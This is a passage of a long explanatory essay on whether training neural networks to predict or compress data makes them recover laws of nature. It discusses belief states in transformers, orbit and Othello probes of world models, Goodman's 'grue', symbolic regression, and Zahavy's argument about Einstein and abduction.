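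He gave his reasons that August in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. A neural network is a circuit, and so a small computer, which means that an algorithm adjusting its weights is in effect searching through programs. The larger the network, the closer this search can come to the ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest program. He also considered compressing two files together. A good enough compressor will use patterns in one file to shorten its description of the other, and the saving measures how much the files have in common.

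Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. Training lowers the code length of the data.
2. The shortest code for data that follow a law contains that law or an equivalent.
3. Training comes close enough to the shortest code for the same to be true of the trained network.

If all three hold, training recovers the law. The first is true almost by definition, as long as "code length" counts only the bits needed to encode the data and not those needed to describe the network. The other two need more support.

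### A walk between two walls

A small example shows how prediction can force a system to track something it never observes. A walker moves along five positions in a row. At positions 2, 3 and 4, she steps left or right with equal probability. Walls at the ends force her to step right from position 1 and left from position 5. The record contains only her steps, L or R.

At each of the three middle positions, the next step is L with probability ½. A system that cared only about the next step could treat all three as one. The probabilities for the next two steps, however, are different:

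| Position now | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 3 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 4 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 0 |

If a predictor treats the three middle positions as one state, it cannot determine whether a step left has brought the walker to the wall, where the next step is certain to be R. A record of the last few steps is not enough either. The walker can alternate between left and right for any length of time, and the record is the same whether she is moving between positions 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. To predict every step as well as possible, a system needs a different internal state for each of the five positions.

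Tracking the walker's position also shortens the record of her steps. A predictor that always gives both outcomes a probability of one half needs one bit per step. In the long run the walker is at a wall a quarter of the time, where the next step is certain, so a predictor that tracks her position needs only three quarters of a bit per step on average. If the rule for tracking takes 200 bits to state, the shorter record makes up for those bits after 800 steps.

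A predictor may merge two histories only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Grouping histories in this way gives the minimal predictive states, which are called "causal states" in computational mechanics, the branch of physics that studies them. The name is unfortunate because the states are defined using only observations, so they are the same for the model of the coins in which X causes Y and the model in which it does not.

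Prediction requires only that the system contain a pattern of five states and the moves between them. A lift in a five-storey building could produce the same record, and a network that predicted it perfectly would contain the same pattern. The second premise therefore needs the words "or an equivalent".

### Belief states inside transformers

If Bob starts reading the record in the middle, he does not know where the walker is. After one L, positions 1 to 4 are equally likely. After a second L, only positions 1 to 3 remain, again equally likely, and after a fourth L in a row she must be at position 1. This list of probabilities for the hidden states is called a belief state, and the best possible predictor must update it with each new symbol. Bob therefore has to track more than the process that generates the walk, which needs only the current position.

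Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers, including one trained on strings from a process with three hidden states. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. A linear probe from the network's 64 internal numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal on held-out data. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the probe did not reproduce it when the researchers shuffled the pairing between strings and beliefs.

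A second process posed the same problem as the middle positions of the walk. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An ideal predictor passes through 36 belief states, many of which give identical odds for the next bit. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later bits. These distinctions were spread over several layers and were not well represented in the last one, where only the next bit matters.

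The processes these networks had to learn have three to five hidden states and are far simpler than natural language. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network used the beliefs. Prediction does not require them to be readable by a linear probe, since someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the second process without representing them linearly.

Ideal belief updating proceeds one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer processes a whole string in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives the distorted beliefs that this produces in the intermediate layers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on exchanges between two interacting agents represent separate beliefs about each agent.

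*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took the largest step, to ordinary language models. The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the models' internal activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers overwrote this part of the activity with an appropriate belief, but became much worse when they used an unrelated one. Yet the model they examined most closely was typically only as accurate as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters, even though its internal activity supported better predictions.

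Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) present evidence on the other side in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained five kinds of network on the same walk, except that the walker could also stand still. They then gave each network small new tasks in which every position had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. A network that generalises by position should give the same label to any two walks that end in the same place. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on this measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, and an older recurrent design scored 0.78. The networks tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as the same, although a perfect predictor has to distinguish these three positions.

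The networks' predictions may not have been close to perfect. Vafa and colleagues report that every network's top-ranked next move was always legal, but standing still is legal everywhere, so a network could pass that test without representing the position. The networks may also have distinguished positions in earlier layers but lost the distinction near the output, as happened with the three-bit process. In that case the information was present, but the networks did not use it by default on new tasks. A semantic model should support such tasks, so finding a belief state with a probe is not enough to show that a network has a semantic model.

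### Kepler and Newton have equally many parameters

Schmidhuber's example was gravity, and one can check it by counting. Take planets that move in one plane around one sun and do not affect each other. Kepler's first law makes each orbit an ellipse with the sun at one focus. To describe it takes three numbers, for the size, the elongation and the direction in which the long axis points, and a fourth for the planet's place on the ellipse at the start. His second law gives the changing speed along the ellipse. His third law makes the square of the period proportional to the cube of the orbit's size, and the constant of proportionality is the same for every planet. (Kepler also needs one bit for the direction of travel.)

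Newton's theory needs two coordinates for a planet's starting position and two for its starting velocity, which again makes four. The shared constant is the sun's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant. The planet's own mass cancels out. For eight planets, each theory needs 33 numbers, and either set can be converted into the other.

Kepler's third law makes the planetary data more compressible. Without it, each planet's period would be a separate number, for a total of 40. Moving from Kepler's theory to Newton's gives no further compression. Both predict exactly the same positions, so the data takes the same number of bits to encode.

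The only remaining difference is the length of the programs. Kepler's program works out what fraction of the period has passed, solves an equation for the angle and places the planet on its ellipse. Newton's program repeats a short loop that calculates the sun's pull, adjusts the velocity and moves the planet a little. Each takes a few lines, and which is shorter depends on what the programming language provides. Kepler's is faster because it can jump to a date a century ahead. For records of this kind, the second premise holds only if Kepler's laws count as an "equivalent" of Newton's. Vafa and colleagues used orbits of this kind in their best-known experiment, since their simulation left out the planets' pull on each other.

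Newton's laws compress a wider set of observations better than Kepler's do. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, enough to pull Saturn noticeably off its ellipse. Someone using Kepler's laws has to record corrections for date after date, and these take up more space as the record gets longer. Someone using Newton's laws needs only one extra number per planet, its mass, and applies the same rule to every pair of bodies.

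Newton's law also explains falling objects and tides, which Kepler's laws don't cover. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so by Newton's law its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller than the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, or about 0.0027, which is what its orbit requires. The tides follow from the difference between the Moon's pull on the near and far sides of the Earth. Sutskever described this situation with his two files. A compressor that has the planets in one file and falling bodies in the other can save bits by finding the law they share.

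Whether training on prediction leads to Newton's theory therefore depends on how varied the data are. Accurate predictions of orbits alone don't show that a model has learned the theory. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) raises a separate difficulty about Einstein, which is that a new theory may arrive when there is hardly any unexplained data to compress.

### Short in which language?

The complexity of data, measured as the length of the shortest program that produces it, depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If two languages can each express any computation, a program written in one can run in the other with an interpreter placed in front of it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the data. The two measures of complexity therefore never differ by more than a constant (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). But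 the constant can be large and real data sets are finite, so someone who favors a peculiar theory can always design a language that makes it the shortest.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in ordinary words in the mid-twentieth century. Call something "grue" if someone first examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2050 or later.

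Whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter definition depends on which words a language takes as basic, so length in general doesn't favour "green". In English, "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this objection by introducing "bleen", which swaps the two colours. To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", those words are simple, and "green" means "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen".

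In an ordinary programming language, a clause such as "and after 2050 use an inverse-cube law" might take 30 bits. Solomonoff's predictor would then give the altered law about a billionth of the weight of the simple one. No observation before 2050 changes that ratio. In a language with the altered law built in, the weights would be reversed.

Solomonoff's inequality still implies that a poor choice of language delays learning but does not prevent it. If emeralds stay green after 2050, users of the bad language will make some bad predictions, but their total loss cannot exceed the length of the correct theory in their language. This does not help anyone who has to act on a prediction before it can be tested.

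Recent work has not removed the problem. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) calls dependence on the language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory and mentions a proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure length relative to all the information a person already has. Replacing an arbitrary language with what a person already knows seems right, but people who know different things may still disagree about what is simple.

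A trained network, at least, has a definite language. Its design, starting weights, training algorithm and input format make some patterns easy to learn and others hard. A network that receives colour values can detect green from the colour alone, but it also needs the date to detect grue. If its input came sorted into grue and bleen instead, it would need the date to detect green. Language models get further help from the vocabulary of their training text, which favours categories that people have found useful for prediction, such as "green" rather than "grue".

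### Whether training finds short codes

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every possible set of data. Schmidhuber acknowledged this and described physicists as working piecemeal, always looking for a program that compresses better than the best one so far. The argument requires only a program short enough that it has to include the law.

Limited computing time is a bigger problem, because it can change what the best achievable code contains. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a secret key into a long string of bits. If these work as cryptographers believe, no feasible calculation can distinguish the string from coin tosses without the key. In that case, no realistic amount of training would reveal the short law that the data follow.

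Their other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule a few lines long. Small patterns travel across the grid, collide and destroy each other. With unlimited computing power, the best way to predict the grid is to run the rule. With limited computing power, it is better to learn the kinds of moving object and how they interact, though describing these can take many more bits than the rule. A network trained on such data may therefore learn a useful theory that differs from the rule that generated the data. For many purposes, this theory would still be a semantic model because its parts stand for objects, just as a biologist's model of a cell is still a model without quantum mechanics.

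The training loss also measures only the length of the encoded data and leaves out the length of the hypothesis. A network could therefore lower its loss by storing the training text in its weights, which would make the hypothesis very long. One solution is for Alice and Bob to start with identical untrained networks and train them in step as the symbols arrive, so that Alice never has to send the weights. The total code length is then the length of the training program plus the losses along the way, so a network that learns quickly gives a short code. Delétang and colleagues note that this method compresses better than sending the weights when a network has very many of them.

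A second answer concerns weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step of training. Musat proved that, for an idealised transformer that runs in a loop and stores its weights with fixed precision, the smallest total size of weights that can compute a function is approximately *K*/log₂ *K*, where *K* is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The approximation becomes exact in the limit as functions grow more complex, so small weights and short programs are closely related. But the theorem describes the network with the smallest weights, which training may not find.

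In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved that there is a training objective for transformers whose minimum gives the best possible compression, up to a constant, as the network's resources grow. They then tested a practical objective of this type on an algorithmic task. The objective favoured a hand-built solution that was highly compressible and generalised well, but standard training algorithms starting from random weights never found it.

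In other cases, networks learn compact solutions without being explicitly trained to. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing in the data to show that there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions of internal activity, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 10, although it could have used more. When the processes interacted, so that tracking them separately lost accuracy, networks still learned the compact version first and added dimensions gradually.

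The premise that training comes close to the shortest code therefore holds for some tasks but not others, and no current theory predicts which. Sutskever himself later told Patel that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which would be surprising if they were close to ideal compressors.

### A corpus records what people write

A language model learns from sentences, and the shortest description of a large body of text has to reproduce those sentences. It must cover spelling, fashions, fiction, advertising and popular mistakes. Facts about the world belong in the description only as far as they help to predict what people wrote. If most writers repeat a false story about Newton, the best compressor of their text will reproduce the false story.

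Sutskever's phrase about a projection of the world is consistent with this, since a projection loses information. His defenders can add that knowing the truth often helps to predict mistakes. A wrong answer to a sum is usually close to the right one, so the shortest way to encode marked homework is probably to do the arithmetic and then record the errors.

How much of the world a compressor recovers depends on how many bits it can save by doing so. A few sentences stating that Saturn takes 29 years to go round the sun need few bits to memorise, and a law of gravity would take more bits than it saved on them. But a thousand positions in an astronomical almanac, printed to six digits, take about 20,000 bits if none of the digits can be predicted, whereas the law and the starting positions might take a tenth of that. A model of the world is therefore most useful for prediction where the text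 contains many detailed consequences of one fact or rule. Elsewhere, it is more useful to remember what people say, so we should expect a network trained on text to contain a mixture of both.

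## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Simulated orbits are a cleaner test than text of whether prediction alone recovers a law of nature. Text records what people write, while the orbits come from a law the experimenters know, and the network receives only positions. Vafa and colleagues, at Harvard and MIT, trained a transformer on such orbits to see whether it would learn Newton's account of forces or only forecast orbits well, as Kepler already could.

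### Ten million solar systems

Each simulated system had a sun and one to ten planets, whose elliptical orbits varied in size and elongation. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. It recorded every body's x and y coordinates once a week in half of the sequences and once every six months in the other half. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins. The axes ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was about two million kilometres wide. The training data contained 10 million sequences, totalling 20 billion tokens, and the network had 109 million weights.

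The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between one record and the next, which makes a high R² easier to get. But the network's mean squared error was also about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

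Many different internal workings could produce the same forecasts, so Vafa and colleagues tested which assumptions the network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. If it has acquired Newton's picture of a solar system, it should assume that what happens next depends only on the present masses, positions and velocities, not on the planet's earlier path.

The probe has five steps:

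1. Invent a task by choosing random weights that combine the six numbers describing a state into a single number.
2. Work out that number for one point in each of 100 sequences, and fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples. The network sees the positions, not the six numbers.
3. Record the copy's answers on other sequences.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.
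5. Take pairs of inputs and measure how closely the answers agree across all the tasks.

If two planets have the same mass, position and velocity around equally heavy suns, every invented task has the same correct answer for both, even if one record began ten years earlier. A network that generalises by state should therefore treat them alike. The test compares the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state's six numbers directly and learns the same tasks. The transformer matched the oracle poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

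One objection is that fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may damage any physics it is meant to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) is subtitled "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". The possibility of such damage is a good reason not to conclude that the original network contained no physics. It matters less for transfer, because people adapt such networks by fine-tuning them, and a theory that is lost in fine-tuning is of little use on new tasks.

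### Arrows and formulas

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength and direction of the sun's pull on each planet in our solar system. They labelled one per cent of the observations, roughly ten per planet, with the correct values. The network predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that copied from the two labelled observations with the most similar states did well.

This result is more damaging than it first appears because the task was easy. The researchers scaled each planet's arrows so that the longest had length 1. The Earth's orbit is nearly circular, so its arrow stays above 0.93. A network that always pointed an arrow of length 1 at the sun would have been nearly right for the Earth.

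The next experiment used 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each, and the network had to predict the strength of the force without any scaling. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, which searches through mathematical formulas for a short one that fits a set of numbers. They wanted to express the network's answers in terms of the two masses and the distance. Newton's law is

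F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*².

The search returned a different, wrong formula for each of five samples of test data. Three of them, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), did not contain the distance. The search recovered Newton's law every time when it used the oracle's answers.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter article, went further, concluding that AI models cannot encode any robust set of laws. The appendix supports neither reading. All five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the test data of a single fine-tuned network, which computes one function. If no short formula fits that function, the search will return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The experiment shows that the network's answers do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network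 switches between laws. The newsletter also made the fair point that the largest language models are about 10,000 times bigger than this network, so its failure may not carry over to them.

### Can anyone tell a planet's mass from its path?

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path does not, because the mass cancels out of the acceleration. The positions do reveal the sun's mass, because planets go round a heavier sun faster at the same distance. But in the main simulation the sun sits at the origin and the planets ignore each other. Replacing a planet as light as Mars with one as heavy as Jupiter would leave the recorded positions unchanged. (In the exact formula for two bodies, the planet's mass has a tiny effect on the period, but only through its sum with the sun's mass, so the record would still not reveal either one separately.)

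Newton could not have calculated the force from such a record because it omits the planets' masses. This omission is significant, since the masses differed by a factor of up to 10,000. The oracle was given the masses.

Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding to the training data the true force at two moments in each test system. A physicist needs only one of these values to find the force at any other moment, by multiplying it by the squared distance to get G*m*₁*m*₂ and then dividing by the squared distance at the new moment. The network could learn from these values only through its weights, so it would have needed to store a constant for each of 1,000 systems and recognise each system from its positions, which depends more on memory than on physics.

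A second version of the experiment is better evidence. It used pairs of bodies with similar masses, both circling their common centre of mass. The lighter body has the wider orbit, so the ratio of their distances from that centre gives the ratio of the masses, while their separation and period give the sum. An astronomer could in principle work out both masses from the positions. The network still failed, and the formula this time was *m*₁/*e*^*r*. But the data may still have been too limited. The bodies had at most a hundredth of our sun's mass, so a typical pair 20 AU apart would take about 900 years to complete an orbit, and a weekly record covers at most 19 years.

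The six numbers in the main probe also include the masses, so the network's score on that probe may be somewhat too low. But the masses don't explain the failure on our own solar system, because scaling the arrows removed the planet's mass from that task.

### Othello boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on the walk between two walls and on the board game Othello. On the walk, networks generalised well by position when there were two positions, but less well as the number rose to five. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes this as the general pattern, in which networks do well on the simplest examples but quickly get worse as the examples become more complex.

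In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps. A transformer trained on the move lists of 20 million games chose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. For the probe, the researchers again assigned arbitrary labels, this time to whole boards. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for giving the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer of the same design with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on the games had not helped.

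Training helped a great deal with more natural tasks. When asked which player had more discs on the board, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. Training had evidently produced a lot of information about the board, in a form better suited to counting discs than to memorising arbitrary labels for whole positions. Vafa and colleagues rightly stress that, across the five network designs, better probe scores went with better results on such tasks, but the probe alone would understate what the transformer had learned.

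The transformer's errors had the same pattern as on the walk. It was much more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed exactly the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the other four designs showed the same gap. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the reproduced boards often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

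*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the error on the next token. That part reinforces only features that affect the next move. The model still represents the rest of the board partly because of "pre-caching", in which training also shapes the model's activity at one move to improve predictions several moves later.

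Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled "outcome", and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again gave wrong laws. The unknown mass can't explain this, since one known force fixes the constant. Ignorance of Newton's law can't explain it either, because the law appeared many times in the models' training data. In the published example, the force changes by only about a tenth from the first position to the last, so a smooth curve through the known values would have predicted the rest well without any physics. Perhaps the models did not work through the 440 values carefully. The test shows that they did not apply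 the law unprompted, not that they lacked knowledge of it.

### Kepler with a hundred positions, Newton with two

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the transformer's failure to its tokens, which stand for coordinate bins. A network starts with a random vector for each bin, so it has to learn during training that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and that the bins lie along a line. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

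Liu and colleagues argue that a network needs accurate distances to compute a force that depends on distance. This is plausible, but the figure of 0.86 describes only the network's input vectors. Later layers must have contained more precise information about position, or the forecasts would have been much worse.

Using fewer bins improved the map. In a simpler experiment on waves, a network with twice as many bins needed a little over twice as much data to learn an equally good map. Another solution is to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, and Liu and colleagues explained why. The network makes long forecasts by feeding its predictions back in as inputs, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to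 the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong histories. With the right amount of noise, the new version predicted better than the best version with bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

Even so, when the network was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the force only imprecisely, with an R² of about 0.9. They recovered the dimensions and direction of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, which suggests that the network was fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. When the network was given only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Results for intermediate numbers of positions fell between these values.

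The reason for choosing two is that Newton's law gives an acceleration. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. If the first two terms are exact, earlier positions add no information.

The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points averages out their errors, whereas a force calculated from two points inherits them. A rough calculation suggests that the same thing happened in the original experiment. Over one week, the sun's pull shifts the Earth by about 0.0145 AU from where a straight line through the last two positions would put it. Positions were rounded to bins 0.0143 AU wide, so the rounding is as large as the effect.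 At Neptune's distance, the effect is 900 times smaller. Nobody could forecast from weekly data this coarse by calculating the force from the last two positions, so fitting a long stretch of the orbit was the sensible method.

Anyone choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one with the less general theory. For planets that don't attract each other, compression gives no reason to prefer Newton's theory, and noise is a reason to prefer Kepler's. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent forces by withholding data that would have improved its forecasts.

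### A probe for force is not yet a law

An R² of 0.999 shows that the network given two positions contains a quantity very close to the gravitational acceleration. But any network that forecasts well from two positions has to supply the last term in the equation above somehow. A long table of the sun's pull at every point in space would also supply it, and a probe for force would succeed just as well on that table.

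Newton's law covers more than such a table. It applies to any number of bodies of any mass, whereas Liu and colleagues' simulation had one sun, always of the same mass. This restriction also makes two positions sufficient. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in the original experiment, a network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the sun pulls. When the sun's mass is known, two positions and the time between them are nearly enough to determine the whole ellipse, so the short context makes Newton's method more convenient but does not rule out Kepler's.

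Several experiments would help to show whether the network has learned the law or only a lookup table. One could double the sun's mass, or add a second sun and see whether the network, perhaps after a few examples, adds the two pulls together. One could also edit the internal activity that encodes the force and check whether the predicted position moves by the right amount in the right direction. Liu and colleagues report none of these experiments, and they did not test their network with the inductive bias probe that the earlier network failed. They suggest that a Newtonian network would handle situations far outside its training data, but call this speculation. They also acknowledge that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for.

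*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) reports a test much closer to what is needed. The researchers trained networks on systems with one type of force at a time, such as gravity, drag or a spring, then had them predict accelerations when several forces acted together on fewer bodies. Forces add, so a network that had learned each one separately should be able to do this. A network designed to recombine what it had learned made small errors, clearly smaller than those of a standard transformer and several other designs. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) similarly found that large networks trained on physical simulations generalise under some conditions but not others, depending on their training data, size and design.

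### Systems with physics built in

Programs that recover physical laws from data existed before language models, and they have usually worked with help from researchers. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used symbolic regression on recordings of springs and pendulums. Their program started with random formulas, kept those that fitted the data best, and recombined and altered them over many rounds. It produced about ten formulas of different lengths, and the researchers picked one by hand.

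The laws the program found depended on which quantities it was given and the range of motion the data covered. Given only the positions of a pendulum, it found the equation of a circle. With velocities it found the formula for energy, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law. When a double pendulum, one hung from the end of another, was swinging wildly, the program found conservation of angular momentum, an approximation that works at high speed because gravity then has little effect. It found the exact energy law once the researchers added recordings of gentle swings.

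Schmidt and Lipson said that the program had done this without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed that in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They proved that the published scoring rule for systems with several variables would give every formula the same score, and they reconstructed the rule that Schmidt and Lipson had probably used. The reconstructed rule already contains physics, because it rewards a formula for satisfying either Newton's second law or a consequence of Hamilton's equations, which restate mechanics in terms of energy. Which of the two it rewards depends on the choice of a plus or minus sign.

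AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program from 2020, recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from Kepler's tables. But Kepler had already placed the sun at the centre and reduced the orbit to a plane when he prepared those tables. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the program failed on direct astronomical observations until researchers gave it ways to change the viewpoint and remove a dimension.

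The best-known success with gravity came from Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data on the real positions of 31 bodies, made up of the sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network treats each body as a point and computes a vector, standing for force, between every pair. Two of Newton's laws were built into the network. The forces two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite (the third law), and the total force on each body is divided by an adjustable number that stands for its mass (the second law). Training had to find this number for every body except the sun, whose number was fixed at 1, and how the force depends on distance and mass.

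Symbolic regression on the arrows tried more than 100 million formulas and found Newton's law of gravity. The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The estimated masses were off by about 9 per cent on average, and by 1.6 per cent after the researchers put the formula into the network and refitted the masses. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Lemos and colleagues call such masses "unidentifiable". Nobody could infer a planet's mass in the main simulation of Vafa and colleagues, for the same reason.

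Vafa and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the laws built into the graph network. Those laws surely explain a large part of it, but the data also differed. Real moons and planets pull on one another, so the NASA record contains evidence about masses that the simulated orbits lacked. The graph network also trained directly on accelerations, whereas the transformer had only rounded positions.

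More recent systems have needed less help, but still some. *AI-Newton* (2025) worked through 46 simulated experiments with balls and springs, defining concepts as it went, and arrived at Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a system that found the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids, including 31 that it had not used for fitting. Its estimate of the strength of the sun's pull was within 0.06 per cent of the accepted value. The researchers assembled the final energy formula from parts that the system had recovered separately.

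Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) explain in *The Dynamics of Discoverability* why such help makes so much difference. Two equations that give the same result at every point a system visits will fit its record equally well, however long the record is. On a circular orbit, for example, the planet's distance from the sun never changes, so a planet held by a spring would move exactly like one held by gravity. An elongated orbit would distinguish them, because the sun would be at the centre of the ellipse with a spring but at a focus with gravity.

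In their main experiments, Gallo and colleagues tested two methods of finding equations on a small model of the atmosphere. When they removed all the correct terms from the list of candidates, one method still produced equations that predicted new data perfectly in two of five cases. When the system moved only slightly, the two methods scored 0.64 and 0.89 out of 1 for recovering the true equations from a list that also contained wrong terms. Both scored 1 when the list contained only the correct terms. When the system did not move at all, even a list of only correct terms was not enough to recover the equations. Prior knowledge can therefore make up for limited data, but only if the data contain some evidence that distinguishes between the two theories.

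## New theories when data are scarce

The orbit experiments gave networks plenty of data and tested whether they would find a known law. But some celebrated theories were developed when there was little data to suggest a new theory, because an older one already fitted nearly everything. Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argues that general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, was such a case and that a language model could not have invented it.

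### Zahavy's argument

By the early twentieth century, Newton's theory had almost no visible faults. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, whatever they are made of. The only known misfit was Mercury's orbit, whose long axis turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the pull of the other planets can explain. Astronomers had proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to account for the difference. Zahavy infers that a system that learns by reducing prediction error would have found hardly any error to reduce, so its training would not have led it towards a new theory of space and time. He uses this inference to argue against Schmidhuber's account of discovery as compression.

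Deduction could not have filled the gap, because it only draws consequences from existing axioms. Einstein found the crucial axiom in 1907, when he realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, just as if they had fallen in a box on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

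Zahavy concludes that this took a third kind of inference, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. Peirce illustrated the difference with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that every bean in the bag is white can deduce that the next one will be white. Someone who draws many beans, all of them white, infers by induction that the rest are white too. Someone who finds white beans on the table infers by abduction that they came from the bag, because that would explain them.

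Zahavy argues that language models lack this ability. Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, and Zahavy thinks he reached the principle by imagining what the physicist in the box would feel. In Zahavy's view, a language model is "structurally incapable" of this step because it has only the language of physics, without the sensations that give it meaning. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

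Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that one searching the literature for contradictions could plausibly notice that Newton's mechanics clashed with Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. He also classes proposing a field theory of gravity, modelled on Maxwell's, as deduction. This is odd, because he defines deduction as guaranteeing its conclusion, and borrowing the form of one theory doesn't guarantee that the new theory is true. It is a way of inventing hypotheses, which he says language models cannot do. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he also accepts that they can pick the most likely explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does. He rules out only "manipulative" abduction, which invents a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

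### Was there nothing to compress?

For the positions of planets, Zahavy is right, and a rough calculation confirms it. In general relativity, the long axis of an orbit turns on each revolution by an angle of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

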